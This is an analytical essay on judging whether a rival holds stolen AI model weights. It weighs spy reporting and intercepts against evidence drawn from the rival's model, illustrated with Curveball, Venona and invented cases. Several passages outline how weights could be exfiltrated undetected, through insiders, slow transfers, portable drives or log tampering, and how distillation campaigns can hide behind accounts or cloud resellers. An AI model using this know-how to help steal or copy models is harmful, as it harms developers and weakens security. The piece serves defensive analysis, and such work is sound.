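# Weighing intelligence reporting against behavioral evidence that a rival holds stolen AI weights

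## What has to be shown: stolen weights, copied outputs or independent work

An AI model's weights are the many billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore sell access to their models' answers and keep the weights to themselves.

A foreign rival might steal a copy of a model's weights without the theft ever being directly discovered. A government or developer that suspects a theft then has to reason from two kinds of indirect evidence. The first comes from spying. Human intelligence is information from people such as recruited agents, defectors and volunteers, while signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and data. An intelligence report is a single item of human or signals intelligence as it reaches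 the people who must judge it. The second kind of evidence comes from the rival's own model. It may show a capability jump, which is a gain larger than expected from the rival's past trend and computing power and from published research. It may also show a behavioral fingerprint, which is a pattern in its answers that investigators use to identify a model or its origin.

Intelligence reporting and behavioral evidence can disagree. A source may firmly report a theft when the rival's model shows no sign of it, or the model may look like a copy when no source has heard of a theft. Analysts need to settle what they suspect the rival of doing before they weigh the two kinds of evidence, because "copied" can refer to several different acts.

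### Why a copy is enough

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To produce equivalent weights independently, a rival needs computing power on that scale, as well as the data and know-how. If it steals the weights, it needs only the architecture, which is the design the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the finished model. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights. An engineer could memorize it, and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

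The developer also can't control a stolen copy by refusing requests, watching for misuse or closing accounts, as it can with a customer. The thief can train the copy further, strip out its safeguards or compress it, producing a derived model, whose weights differ from the original's but were made from them. Possession means holding a working copy, even if the holder never does anything visible with it, such as putting it into a public product.

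### Why the developer's logs may show nothing

Stealing data leaves the original in place, so the only evidence left is whatever the developer's systems recorded about the access. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Several would leave an ordinary-looking log entry or none. An intruder with an employee's password looks like that employee in the logs, and a bribed employee can use their own account. A thief may prefer another, less protected copy, or go through a supplier whose systems the developer does not monitor. A skilled intruder may also tamper with the logs, and hardware protection for monitoring logs first appears at level 4 of RAND's five security levels.

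The developer's best chance of detecting a theft is the size of the file. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, which makes stealing them hard but possible (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A sudden transfer of that size ought to set off an alarm. But a thief could send three terabytes over 90 days at about three megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video stream, or copy them to a portable drive.

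RAND's security levels indicate who could steal a model's weights, because each level is defined by the attackers it would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is for criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders, level 4 for the routine operations of the leading state hacking services, and level 5 for those services' top-priority operations. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal points out that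 in its August risk report, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer does better.

All this is evidence of opportunity. It raises the prior probability of a theft, meaning how likely one was before any particular report arrived, but it doesn't show whether one happened. It also affects how much clean logs should reassure a developer. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose that logs are nearly always clean when nobody has stolen anything, and that half of all competent thefts leave them clean too. Clean logs are then about twice as probable without a theft as with one, which is mildly reassuring. If the suspect is a state service that leaves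 clean logs nine times in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the logs are almost no evidence against a theft. These figures are invented, but clean logs are weaker evidence when the suspect is better at hiding a theft, and RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

### Four hypotheses about a strong rival model

When a rival turns up with a surprisingly good model, or an intelligence report claims a theft, four explanations deserve a hearing:

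1. **Stolen weights in the product.** The rival's public model runs on the victim's weights or derives from them.
2. **Distillation.** The rival trained its own model on the outputs of the victim's model. This takes access to the answers and no access to the weights.
3. **Independent work.** The rival built its model without the victim's weights or outputs.
4. **Secret possession.** The rival holds stolen weights and uses them only out of sight. Its public model is something else.

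Distillation usually leaves the most evidence, and the victim holds it, because the rival has to query the victim's model, normally through accounts that somebody opened and paid for. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts this evidence into four groups: what the prompts ask for, who holds and pays for the account, which network addresses the requests come from, and how the requester behaves over time (such as using the same template across many accounts). A developer can count the exchanges very precisely. Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million exchanges to five distillation campaigns in a September 2026 report, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language summary, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026).

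This record has gaps because cloud companies also sell access to the leading models, and a rival that buys it from one of them leaves its traces with that company. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. So a developer that finds no suspicious accounts on its own service has not ruled out distillation.

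If the rival's product runs on stolen weights, the victim may have no record of the theft. Investigators can still use statistical methods known as provenance tests to compare the product's answers with the original model's, and its weights too if the rival publishes them. There would be further signs inside the rival company, such as engineers who handled the stolen file or a finished model with no training run large enough to have produced it, but only an agent or an intercept is likely to reveal them.

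Secret possession is the hardest of the four to detect, because the rival's public model may not derive from the stolen weights at all, so outsiders may find no sign of the theft by questioning it. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a forum post that describes itself as hastily written, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. This argument is weaker for a country with large AI companies of its own. But even there, selling the model would let outsiders inspect it for signs of theft, and a government that wants it for cyber operations or research gives up little by hiding it.

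The holder can also study the stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A rival could apply those methods to a model it trains from scratch. Its public model would then be better because of the theft, even though nothing in it would descend from the stolen weights.

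The rival holds nearly all the evidence that could prove independent work: computing bills, failed experiments, drafts and data purchases. "Independent" here means only that the rival used neither the victim's weights nor its outputs. It may still have the victim's methods, which spread through conversations, documents and employees who change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that picks up sixteen months' worth of methods needs a quarter of the computing power it needed before. It may have got them from a spy, published papers or its own staff. Toner warned the senators against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, and called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative."

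More than one hypothesis can be true of the same rival. A company might distill one developer's model through paid accounts while secretly holding another developer's weights. A rival could also run stolen weights on its own machines and train its public model on the answers. That model would show the signs of distillation because it was distilled, but no developer or cloud company would have account records of the copying. Whether the rival holds the weights is a separate question from where its public model came from, and evidence that settles the second may not settle the first.

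### What "they copied our model" can mean

In an invented case, a company called Harrow releases a model that sometimes introduces itself as the assistant of a competitor, Northfield, when a user writes to it in Portuguese. An engineer at Northfield says, "They copied our model." A week later, an intelligence service intercepts a call in which a Harrow manager says the company has Northfield's model now.

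Both pieces of evidence, the engineer's sentence and the manager's, are consistent with two explanations. In one, Harrow opened 5,000 accounts with Northfield, collected ten million answers and trained its own model on them, and the model picked up the assistant's name from those answers. In the other, a Northfield technician sold a three-terabyte file of model weights, and Harrow's product is that model with some further training.

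The difference matters a good deal to Northfield. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but, as Toner told the committee, it cannot take a model wholesale. If Harrow copied outputs, it has its own model that imitates Northfield's on the subjects Harrow asked about, and Northfield can respond by closing accounts. If Harrow has the stolen weights, it has the whole model, including abilities that Northfield blocks its customers from using, and Northfield still employs the technician.

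Likelihood ratios show why the slip in Portuguese does not help distinguish theft from distillation. Suppose the probability of a model making the slip is 30% if it derived from Northfield's weights, 30% if Harrow had distilled it, and 2% if Harrow had worked independently (Northfield answers turn up on the web, and any developer might train on them by accident). The slip is then fifteen times as probable under either kind of copying as under independent work. The ratio between theft and distillation is 1, so the slip should not change anyone's estimate of how likely one is relative to the other.

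Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and software engineering than on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to extract. But developers with limited resources would produce the same pattern if they put useful skills first, and CNAS concludes that outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

### No public confirmation of a stolen frontier model

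As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a rival stole the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Toner's testimony in April listed AI trade secrets already stolen from leading firms, none of which were weights. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of its methods. Linwei Ding, then a Google employee, took confidential files, many about the company's AI chips. Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American developers. The December reporting on security at OpenAI and Anthropic also describes weight theft as a risk and reports no instance of it.

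RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model of the time leaked permanently. The cases are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in early 2024. Neither was a theft by a rival that kept the copy to itself.

The many public accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports one example, a September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies named six firms. Distillation is easy to confuse with stealing weights because the same terms are used for both, so a headline about "model theft" may not involve a stolen file. A bill before Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets distillation, and RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways of getting at a model's weights.

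The lack of a confirmed case is perhaps somewhat reassuring about criminals, since they tend to sell or publish what they steal. It is less reassuring about states, which are certainly trying to get inside the AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied to it for jobs. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a capable state had taken a frontier model's weights two years ago, the public record would probably look much as it does now.

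## Human sources and intercepted communications: what they can show and how they fail

Unlike behavioral evidence, intelligence reporting can reveal that a rival secretly holds stolen weights. For example, a technician at Harrow, the fictional company accused of copying Northfield's model, might talk about a stolen copy that no customer can access.

Something like this happened in Iraq in 1995. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US agencies thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. By August 1995, UN inspectors had already confronted Iraq over suspicious imports of bacterial growth media. That month Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's weapons programs, defected, and Iraq then admitted that it had made 30,165 liters. The figures come from the *Case Study* (2005) of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out why American intelligence had been so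 wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Most of what the commission wrote about biological weapons concerns a different Iraqi, who made up his story.

### From a stolen file to a report

Before an analyst reads an intelligence report, somebody has seen an event or spoken about it, somebody else has written that down, and often a translator and a second agency have handled the result. Four possible reports about Harrow show what has to go right at these steps.

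In the first, a Harrow engineer says that he has seen Northfield's weights on a company server. His claim is reliable only if he works there, has access to that server, could tell what the files were, and is telling the truth. The intelligence officer who meets him must also write down what he said rather than what it seemed to mean. Identifying the files is difficult. A folder called "northfield" might contain the weights, but an engineer who distills Northfield's model could give the same name to the answers he collected, or to the model he trained on them. The folder could also hold the weights of a smaller model, since some developers publish those for anyone to download. The engineer could resolve much of this uncertainty by noting the size of the files and the dimensions of the tables of numbers inside them. Copying out a few thousand of the numbers would be better, because Northfield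 could compare them with the original. Further training or compression would change the numbers, but probably not beyond recognition.

Now suppose the source is a salesman who has only heard about the files. For his report to be accurate, some unknown person must have gotten right everything the engineer had to, and every retelling must have preserved it. The officer can test the salesman's honesty thoroughly and still learn very little, because the salesman may be faithfully repeating someone else's mistake. A second salesman who confirms the story may have heard it at the same lunch. That would be circular reporting, in which reports seem independent but share one origin.

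When an intelligence service intercepts a manager's boast, it has his own words and doesn't have to trust an agent. But it must have identified the speaker, translated him correctly and heard enough of the call to know what he was talking about. The manager must also have known the facts and had no reason to exaggerate them.

An intercepted file transfer doesn't depend on a source's honesty, but it may not reveal what was sent. A service that monitors an undersea cable might see three terabytes leave Northfield's network for a rented server abroad, and a similar amount travel from there to Harrow a week later. If the traffic is encrypted, the service knows only the sizes, times and addresses. Northfield also sends out backups, training data and legitimate copies of its own weights, and a thief can compress the file or send it in pieces so that the sizes do not match. If the service can read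 the traffic, it can sample the numbers, as the engineer could, but that shows only that the weights reached a certain address. The service still has to find out who controls the machine there and whether the copy is complete enough to run.

The risk of failure grows with each link. If a report depends on five links and each has a 90% chance of holding, all five hold only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If any link breaks, the report provides little or no evidence, and the analysts should return to the probability they started with rather than conclude that Harrow is innocent.

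### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants to hide them from inspectors. The commission did not name the foreign service that interviewed him, but the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* identifies it as Germany's BND. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him but passed on his claims. The Defense HUMINT Service, which ran human sources for the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, turned these claims into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was telling the truth. One of its officials told the commission that it saw itself as a "conduit" and that judging the reports was up to the analysts who read them.

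The commission disagreed, and its reasons describe how to check a source. Analysts can ask whether a story is consistent, whether it is technically plausible, and whether the source could have known it. The source's handlers have to confirm that he had the access he claims, examine his motives, and make sure that no hostile service controls him. Curveball did well on the analysts' checks. American contractors even reproduced the design he had described and found that it worked. This was evidence that he understood the engineering, but Iraq might still never have built such a plant.

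Three other sources seemed to corroborate Curveball, with one report each. The first took back his story in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group. Defense HUMINT announced in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again within a few months. That left only the third source's report. Analysts also had documents and pictures of some of the places Curveball described, but a CIA officer who distrusted him argued in December 2002 that these showed only that he had been to those places, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

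By then the US agencies had issued their joint estimate of October 2002, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It cited multiple sources for the mobile plants and described Curveball as "credible." Its writers apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

Several warning signs had suggested that Curveball was unreliable. The Germans had said that the Americans could not meet him, partly because he spoke no English. When one American did meet him, in May 2000, Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but that parts of his behavior were typical of fabricators. Most seriously, pictures of one site showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used.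 Analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception and suggested that the wall might be temporary.

Nobody had told Secretary of State Colin Powell about these doubts, and he included the mobile plants in his speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret program had begun. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency concluded that he had invented the story, possibly to win permanent asylum, and withdrew his reports that May.

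Accounts still differ on what he originally claimed. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had never said he made germ weapons or saw anyone else make them, which is hard to reconcile with the accident. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005) describes him as claiming to be a project manager who had helped design the mobile plants. The interview transcripts might have settled the matter before the war, but the Germans refused to give them to the CIA, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

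The WMD Commission thought the root cause of the error was what analysts already believed. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so analysts needed little corroboration to believe a source who said it was hiding them again. They would probably be similarly quick to believe a source who reported the theft of a frontier model's weights, because nearly everyone who works on the problem expects states to attempt it.

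CIA analysts wrote that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed the mobile plants to be "well hidden." The commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that there was nothing to find. Someone who believes that Harrow has hidden Northfield's weights can make the same mistake with Harrow's public model. If that model would look ordinary whether or not Harrow had a hidden copy, its ordinary look is not evidence either way. The wall, by contrast, was informative because it contradicted something specific that Curveball had said. An analyst should therefore press a source for claims that somebody else can check, such as which data center holds the file and when it arrived.

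### Honest mistakes and forged papers

Sources also mislead without lying. In September 2002 an allied service reported that a senior Iraqi official had indicated that Iraq was making and stockpiling chemical weapons. The official later denied saying anything like this. Another report, which analysts counted among their most significant on chemical weapons, concerned a factory whose castor oil could supposedly be used to make sarin. Castor beans contain the poison ricin, but sarin is a synthetic nerve agent that is not made from castor oil.

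A source in Harrow's finance department might see an invoice for "Northfield model access" and wrongly report that Harrow had acquired the model. His officer, who may know no more about machine learning than he does, then has to choose between "access," "copy" and "weights" when writing the report, and the analysts will probably never see the invoice.

Documents need checking too. In October 2002, US agencies received the papers behind earlier reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency got copies, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. They contained misspelled words, forged signatures and the wrong day of the week for a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," a date that fell on a Friday. The CIA then withdrew three reports.

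A sample of weights would be much harder to fake. Nobody without access to the original could make up matching numbers, so a match would prove that somebody had obtained at least part of the file. It would not prove that Harrow had, because a thief in a third country could pass the sample to an intelligence service and blame a competitor.

### Planted sources, and a real one who looked planted

Intelligence services are wary of volunteers because their opponents send false ones. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) examines one of them, a KGB officer the CIA called GTPROLOGUE. He offered his services to the Americans as part of a disinformation campaign to protect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for Moscow.

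Planted reports are particularly difficult to handle in a case of stolen weights because their main claim can be true. A false volunteer might correctly report that Harrow has Northfield's weights but falsely add that hackers took them from a supplier. Northfield would then spend months investigating the supplier while the technician who had sold the weights stayed in his job. A rival could also plant a false claim that it has the weights, perhaps to provoke an accusation that it could later disprove. Or it could plant a reassuring story that it had tried to steal the weights and failed.

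One way to test a volunteer is to ask what the other side would lose by revealing his information if it were true. A service that sends a false volunteer has to give him something genuine to hand over, and it will choose material it can spare. The KGB, for example, often used technical manuals for Soviet export weapons. A rival would lose a good deal by revealing the location of the server that holds the stolen copy, but nothing by passing on a description of Northfield's file that anyone could have pieced together from public papers.

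But an intelligence service can also be too suspicious. Christopher Cooke, a US Air Force lieutenant whose unit in Kansas operated Titan II nuclear missiles, visited the Soviet embassy in Washington three times between December 1980 and May 1981 and offered missile secrets, including launch codes. He also recommended spying techniques and asked the Soviets to call him "Scorpion." They took the information but decided not to work with him, because they could not tell whether the Americans had sent him as bait or he was just immature.

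He was genuine. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer*, the Air Force reportedly had to change targets and codes for its Titan missiles. Judged by what the United States stood to lose, his information should have counted strongly in his favor, but the Soviets could hardly test whether a launch code was real.

An American investigator was just as slow to believe it. Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Cooke v. Orser* (1982) reproduces the trial judge's findings on how the Air Force handled the case. On May 7, 1981, two days after his arrest, Cooke signed a 17-page statement that largely cleared him. The acting chief of counterintelligence at the Air Force's investigations office thought he might be the naive student he seemed to be, since spies "just don't walk in the front door of the Soviet Embassy." Two days later, believing he now had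 immunity, Cooke began to admit much more. Polygraph examiners concluded that he had told them everything, but his command maintained that he had not satisfactorily passed the test. The appeals court ordered the charges dismissed because officers had led him to expect that they would not prosecute him.

So both sides doubted Cooke, largely because real spies were not supposed to behave as he did. That standard is a poor one, since odd behavior is about as likely in a genuine volunteer as in a false one, and a well-prepared false one may behave more normally than either. (The CIA faced the same choice in 1995, when a volunteer brought it a Chinese document about the American W88 warhead.)

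### What "we now have their model" could mean

An intercept shows what somebody said, but how likely it is to be true depends on who was speaking, to whom and why. A manager may exaggerate to impress an investor, or repeat to his boss a claim that an engineer made to get more money for a project. If all that was intercepted from the Harrow manager is one sentence, "We now have their model," without the call before it or the email after it, the service may not be able to tell why he said that.

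To judge how much evidence the sentence provides, the analysts need to estimate how often they would overhear something like it under each of the four hypotheses. The figures below are invented and assume the service has been listening to Harrow's managers for six months.

| Hypothesis | What the manager could mean | Chance of overhearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights in the product | The stolen copy is running and Harrow is building on it | 30% |
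| Distillation | The imitation trained on Northfield's answers is finished | 20% |
| Independent work | Harrow has bought access to Northfield's model, or downloaded a small one that Northfield publishes | 5% |
| Secret possession | The same innocent things, or the hidden copy | 8% |

People who have distilled a model also talk about having it, so the sentence, though it reads as an admission of possession, is only one and a half times as probable if Harrow's product runs on stolen weights as it is if Harrow distilled the model. It is two and a half times as probable under distillation as under secret possession, because the few people who know about a hidden copy will presumably avoid the subject on the phone. The 8% for secret possession consists of the 5% chance of innocent talk, which remains even if Harrow is hiding a copy, and 3% for a slip by someone who knows about it.

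A different sentence could be much stronger evidence, even if it never mentions theft. Suppose a Harrow engineer asks a colleague how Northfield arranges the layers of its model because "the file won't load." Someone who has stolen weights without the architecture has exactly this problem. A company that distilled Northfield's model designed its own model, so it has no such file to load, and a model that Northfield published would come with instructions. The engineer's question would therefore be hard to explain without theft.

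All of this assumes that the speakers do not know anyone is listening. If Harrow suspects that its phones are tapped, it can stage a conversation, and if Northfield suddenly tightens its security the next day, Harrow has learned that the tap is real. The possibility of staging is a reason for caution, but analysts can also be too suspicious. In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and two years later a war scare broke out in the Soviet Union. Some observers dismissed it all as disinformation. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, concluded that those who thought the fear was genuine were closer to the truth.

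### Venona and the limits of good evidence

The best-known case of intercepts exposing a theft of technical secrets is Venona, an American program to decrypt Soviet cables. Venona began on February 1, 1943, according to a history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. The Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet diplomatic messages since 1939 without studying them. When codebreakers studied them, they found that some were about spying.

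One source, whom the cables called first REST and then CHARLES, had been inside the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. On April 10, 1945, Moscow told its New York station that his information was "of great value" and asked for more technical detail. These cables were much better evidence than Harrow's "we now have their model" because the writers were intelligence officers reporting to each other in a code they trusted, and they described what the source had handed over, including how to set off the bomb.

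But the evidence came late. Investigators identified CHARLES as the physicist Klaus Fuchs only around the time of the first Soviet atomic test, on August 29, 1949, more than four years after he had given the Soviets his information. Haynes and Klehr (1999) write in *Venona* that atomic espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by several years and made it considerably cheaper. The codebreakers also read only a fraction of the traffic, so a person's absence from the decrypted cables was little evidence of innocence.

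Prosecutors also could not use the cables in court without revealing that the United States had read them. Fuchs, by then working in Britain, confessed in January 1950, and a British court convicted him based on his confession. The decrypts also pointed to a second physicist, Theodore Hall, who did not confess when the FBI questioned him and never faced charges.

The Soviets learned about Venona long before the American public did. William Weisband, who worked alongside the codebreakers, told Moscow what they were doing. Spartacus Educational's *Venona Project* quotes a Soviet account saying that his information led to "defensive measures" that made American codebreaking less effective. The CIA's director released the first translations in July 1995, according to the foreword to the agency's *Venona* volume.

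A government with good evidence about Harrow would have the same difficulty, because the more specific the evidence, the more easily publishing it could expose the source. Many people might have told an intelligence service that Harrow "has Northfield's model," but perhaps only four could have given it the server's name and the file's size. If those details appeared in a newspaper, Harrow would know whom to question. If the government published the engineer's remark about the file that wouldn't load, Harrow would know which phone line was tapped and could stop using it.

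Secrecy also protects bad evidence. Before Powell's speech, CIA officers warned that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if anyone exposed him. The Germans let the Americans use his information publicly but did not want to be named, and they would not vouch that it was true. People who heard the speech had no way to learn any of this.

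## Sudden gains in a rival's model, and their absence

Anyone with an account can test Harrow's public model. They may first notice that it has suddenly become very good. Suppose Harrow's last three models each matched Northfield's about seven months late. (Chinese models have trailed American ones by about that much on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.) If Harrow's new model matches Northfield's latest within a month, people at Northfield will wonder how Harrow caught up so quickly.

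The gain counts as a capability jump only if it beats a forecast based on Harrow's past trend, its known computing power, and published research. The forecast needs all three because a developer that has just bought ten times as many chips, or adopted a method its competitor published last month, should beat its own trend. The forecast also needs a margin of error, because progress is uneven even without stolen weights. If 5% of releases made without stolen weights beat the top of the forecast range on any one test, an analyst who looks at ten independent tests of such a release has a 40% chance of seeing at least one false "jump" (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

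The forecast uses only what outsiders know, so a jump may show only that they did not know enough. To conclude that Harrow stole the weights, an analyst needs to establish that the gain is real, that Harrow could not have achieved it alone, and that theft explains it better than distillation, hiring, leaked methods, smuggled chips or good research.

### Is the gain real?

Benchmarks, the tests used to compare models, can make an ordinary improvement look enormous. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for scoring a level, which squares the ratio of the actions a first-time human player needs to the actions the model needs. A model that needs four times as many actions as the person gets about 6% of the credit. If it halves its actions it gets 25%, and if it halves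 them again it gets 100%. Both improvements halve the number of actions, but the second looks four times as large on a chart.

Changes to the software around a model can also raise its scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model itself, did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In September 2026 its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An analyst who compared Harrow's old model on the first setup with its new model on the second could see a sudden gain even if the new model were no better.

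Even a real gain can be large on one test and modest on another. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it announced "another significant jump in cyber capabilities" (quoted in ptd, 2026, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). The new model gained five points on the broad index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It also beat the trend on a test of judgment in designing experiments, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, cautioned that this score might involve leakage, which usually means that the model had already seen some of the test material. Northfield would do best to run Harrow's old and new models itself, on the same setup, with questions it has never published.

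### Honest jumps

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and frontier models scored below 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 81.2%.

OpenAI could hardly have copied its September result from a competitor's public model, since nobody else had scored as high. Published research would not have led anyone to expect the result either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets" and gives few details. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, found the model impressive but was disappointed that outsiders knew so little about how it works. OpenAI's own staff, who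 knew how it was built, later described the model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning as "a dramatic jump above the pre-existing trend."

Outsiders can inspect how some other jumps were made. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records that scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark stayed below 20% for five years, until the winner of the 2024 contest reached 55.5%. On the second benchmark, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal notes that the 2026 winners' programs are open source. One entry, a model with only 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

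A jump is weaker evidence of theft the more often honest developers make them. Suppose one honest release in five shows a jump on a test Northfield cares about. Even if stolen weights always produced a jump, it would be only five times as probable with a theft as without one. An analyst who put the chance of theft at 2% before seeing a jump should raise it to about 9% afterward.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

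A gain can also look inexplicable because outsiders have misread what it cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. RAND cites a training cost fourteen times as high for GPT-4, an older model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1. Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment," and it was natural to think DeepSeek had either discovered something extraordinary or cheated.

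But the figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said in its report that this left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Comparing the figure with an American company's whole research budget is therefore misleading, because that budget includes such earlier work.

The chip time used to train V3 was unremarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training computation to a model of V3's design and got about 2.5 million hours. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which saves a great deal of computation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million hours, on a similar chip, for gpt-oss, a smaller model from OpenAI. These comparisons don't explain why V3 was so good, because the formulas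 predict only how much computation a model needs.

Distillation may be part of the answer. The three US agencies behind the September 2026 advisory called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the cost of data that, they said, DeepSeek had obtained by distilling American models. They have a fair point that somebody else paid to produce that data, but, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, they gave no cost estimate of their own. Most of the models they list as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after December 2024, so their answers cannot have gone into the training run that DeepSeek was describing, though answers from earlier versions of GPT-4 could have. Even if the agencies are entirely right, they have shown that DeepSeek left out the cost of distilled data, not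 that it stole weights.

### Other ways to get ahead

Harrow may have more computing power than outsiders know. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. According to Just Security, Chinese developers have also used cloud services in third countries and physically carried training data to data centers in Southeast Asia. A company with smuggled chips has a good reason to understate its computing power, which makes its model look as though it must have had other help.

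Harrow may also have learned Northfield's methods from engineers it hired, or started from weights that another developer publishes for anyone to download. Published weights would give it a strong model quickly and cheaply, without theft.

Distillation is the hardest alternative to rule out. CNAS argues that it lets developers make larger gains at each step and reduces the load on their own chips, because the American company's hardware generates the training data. The three agencies said that it brings "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower spending (quoted in Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*). They also say that another Chinese company, Moonshot, used Claude's answers to train its Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation produces models that appear to match American ones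 at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Harrow could also distill Northfield's model indirectly, by training on answers from another company's model that had itself been distilled from Northfield's, in which case Northfield would find no trace of Harrow in its account records.

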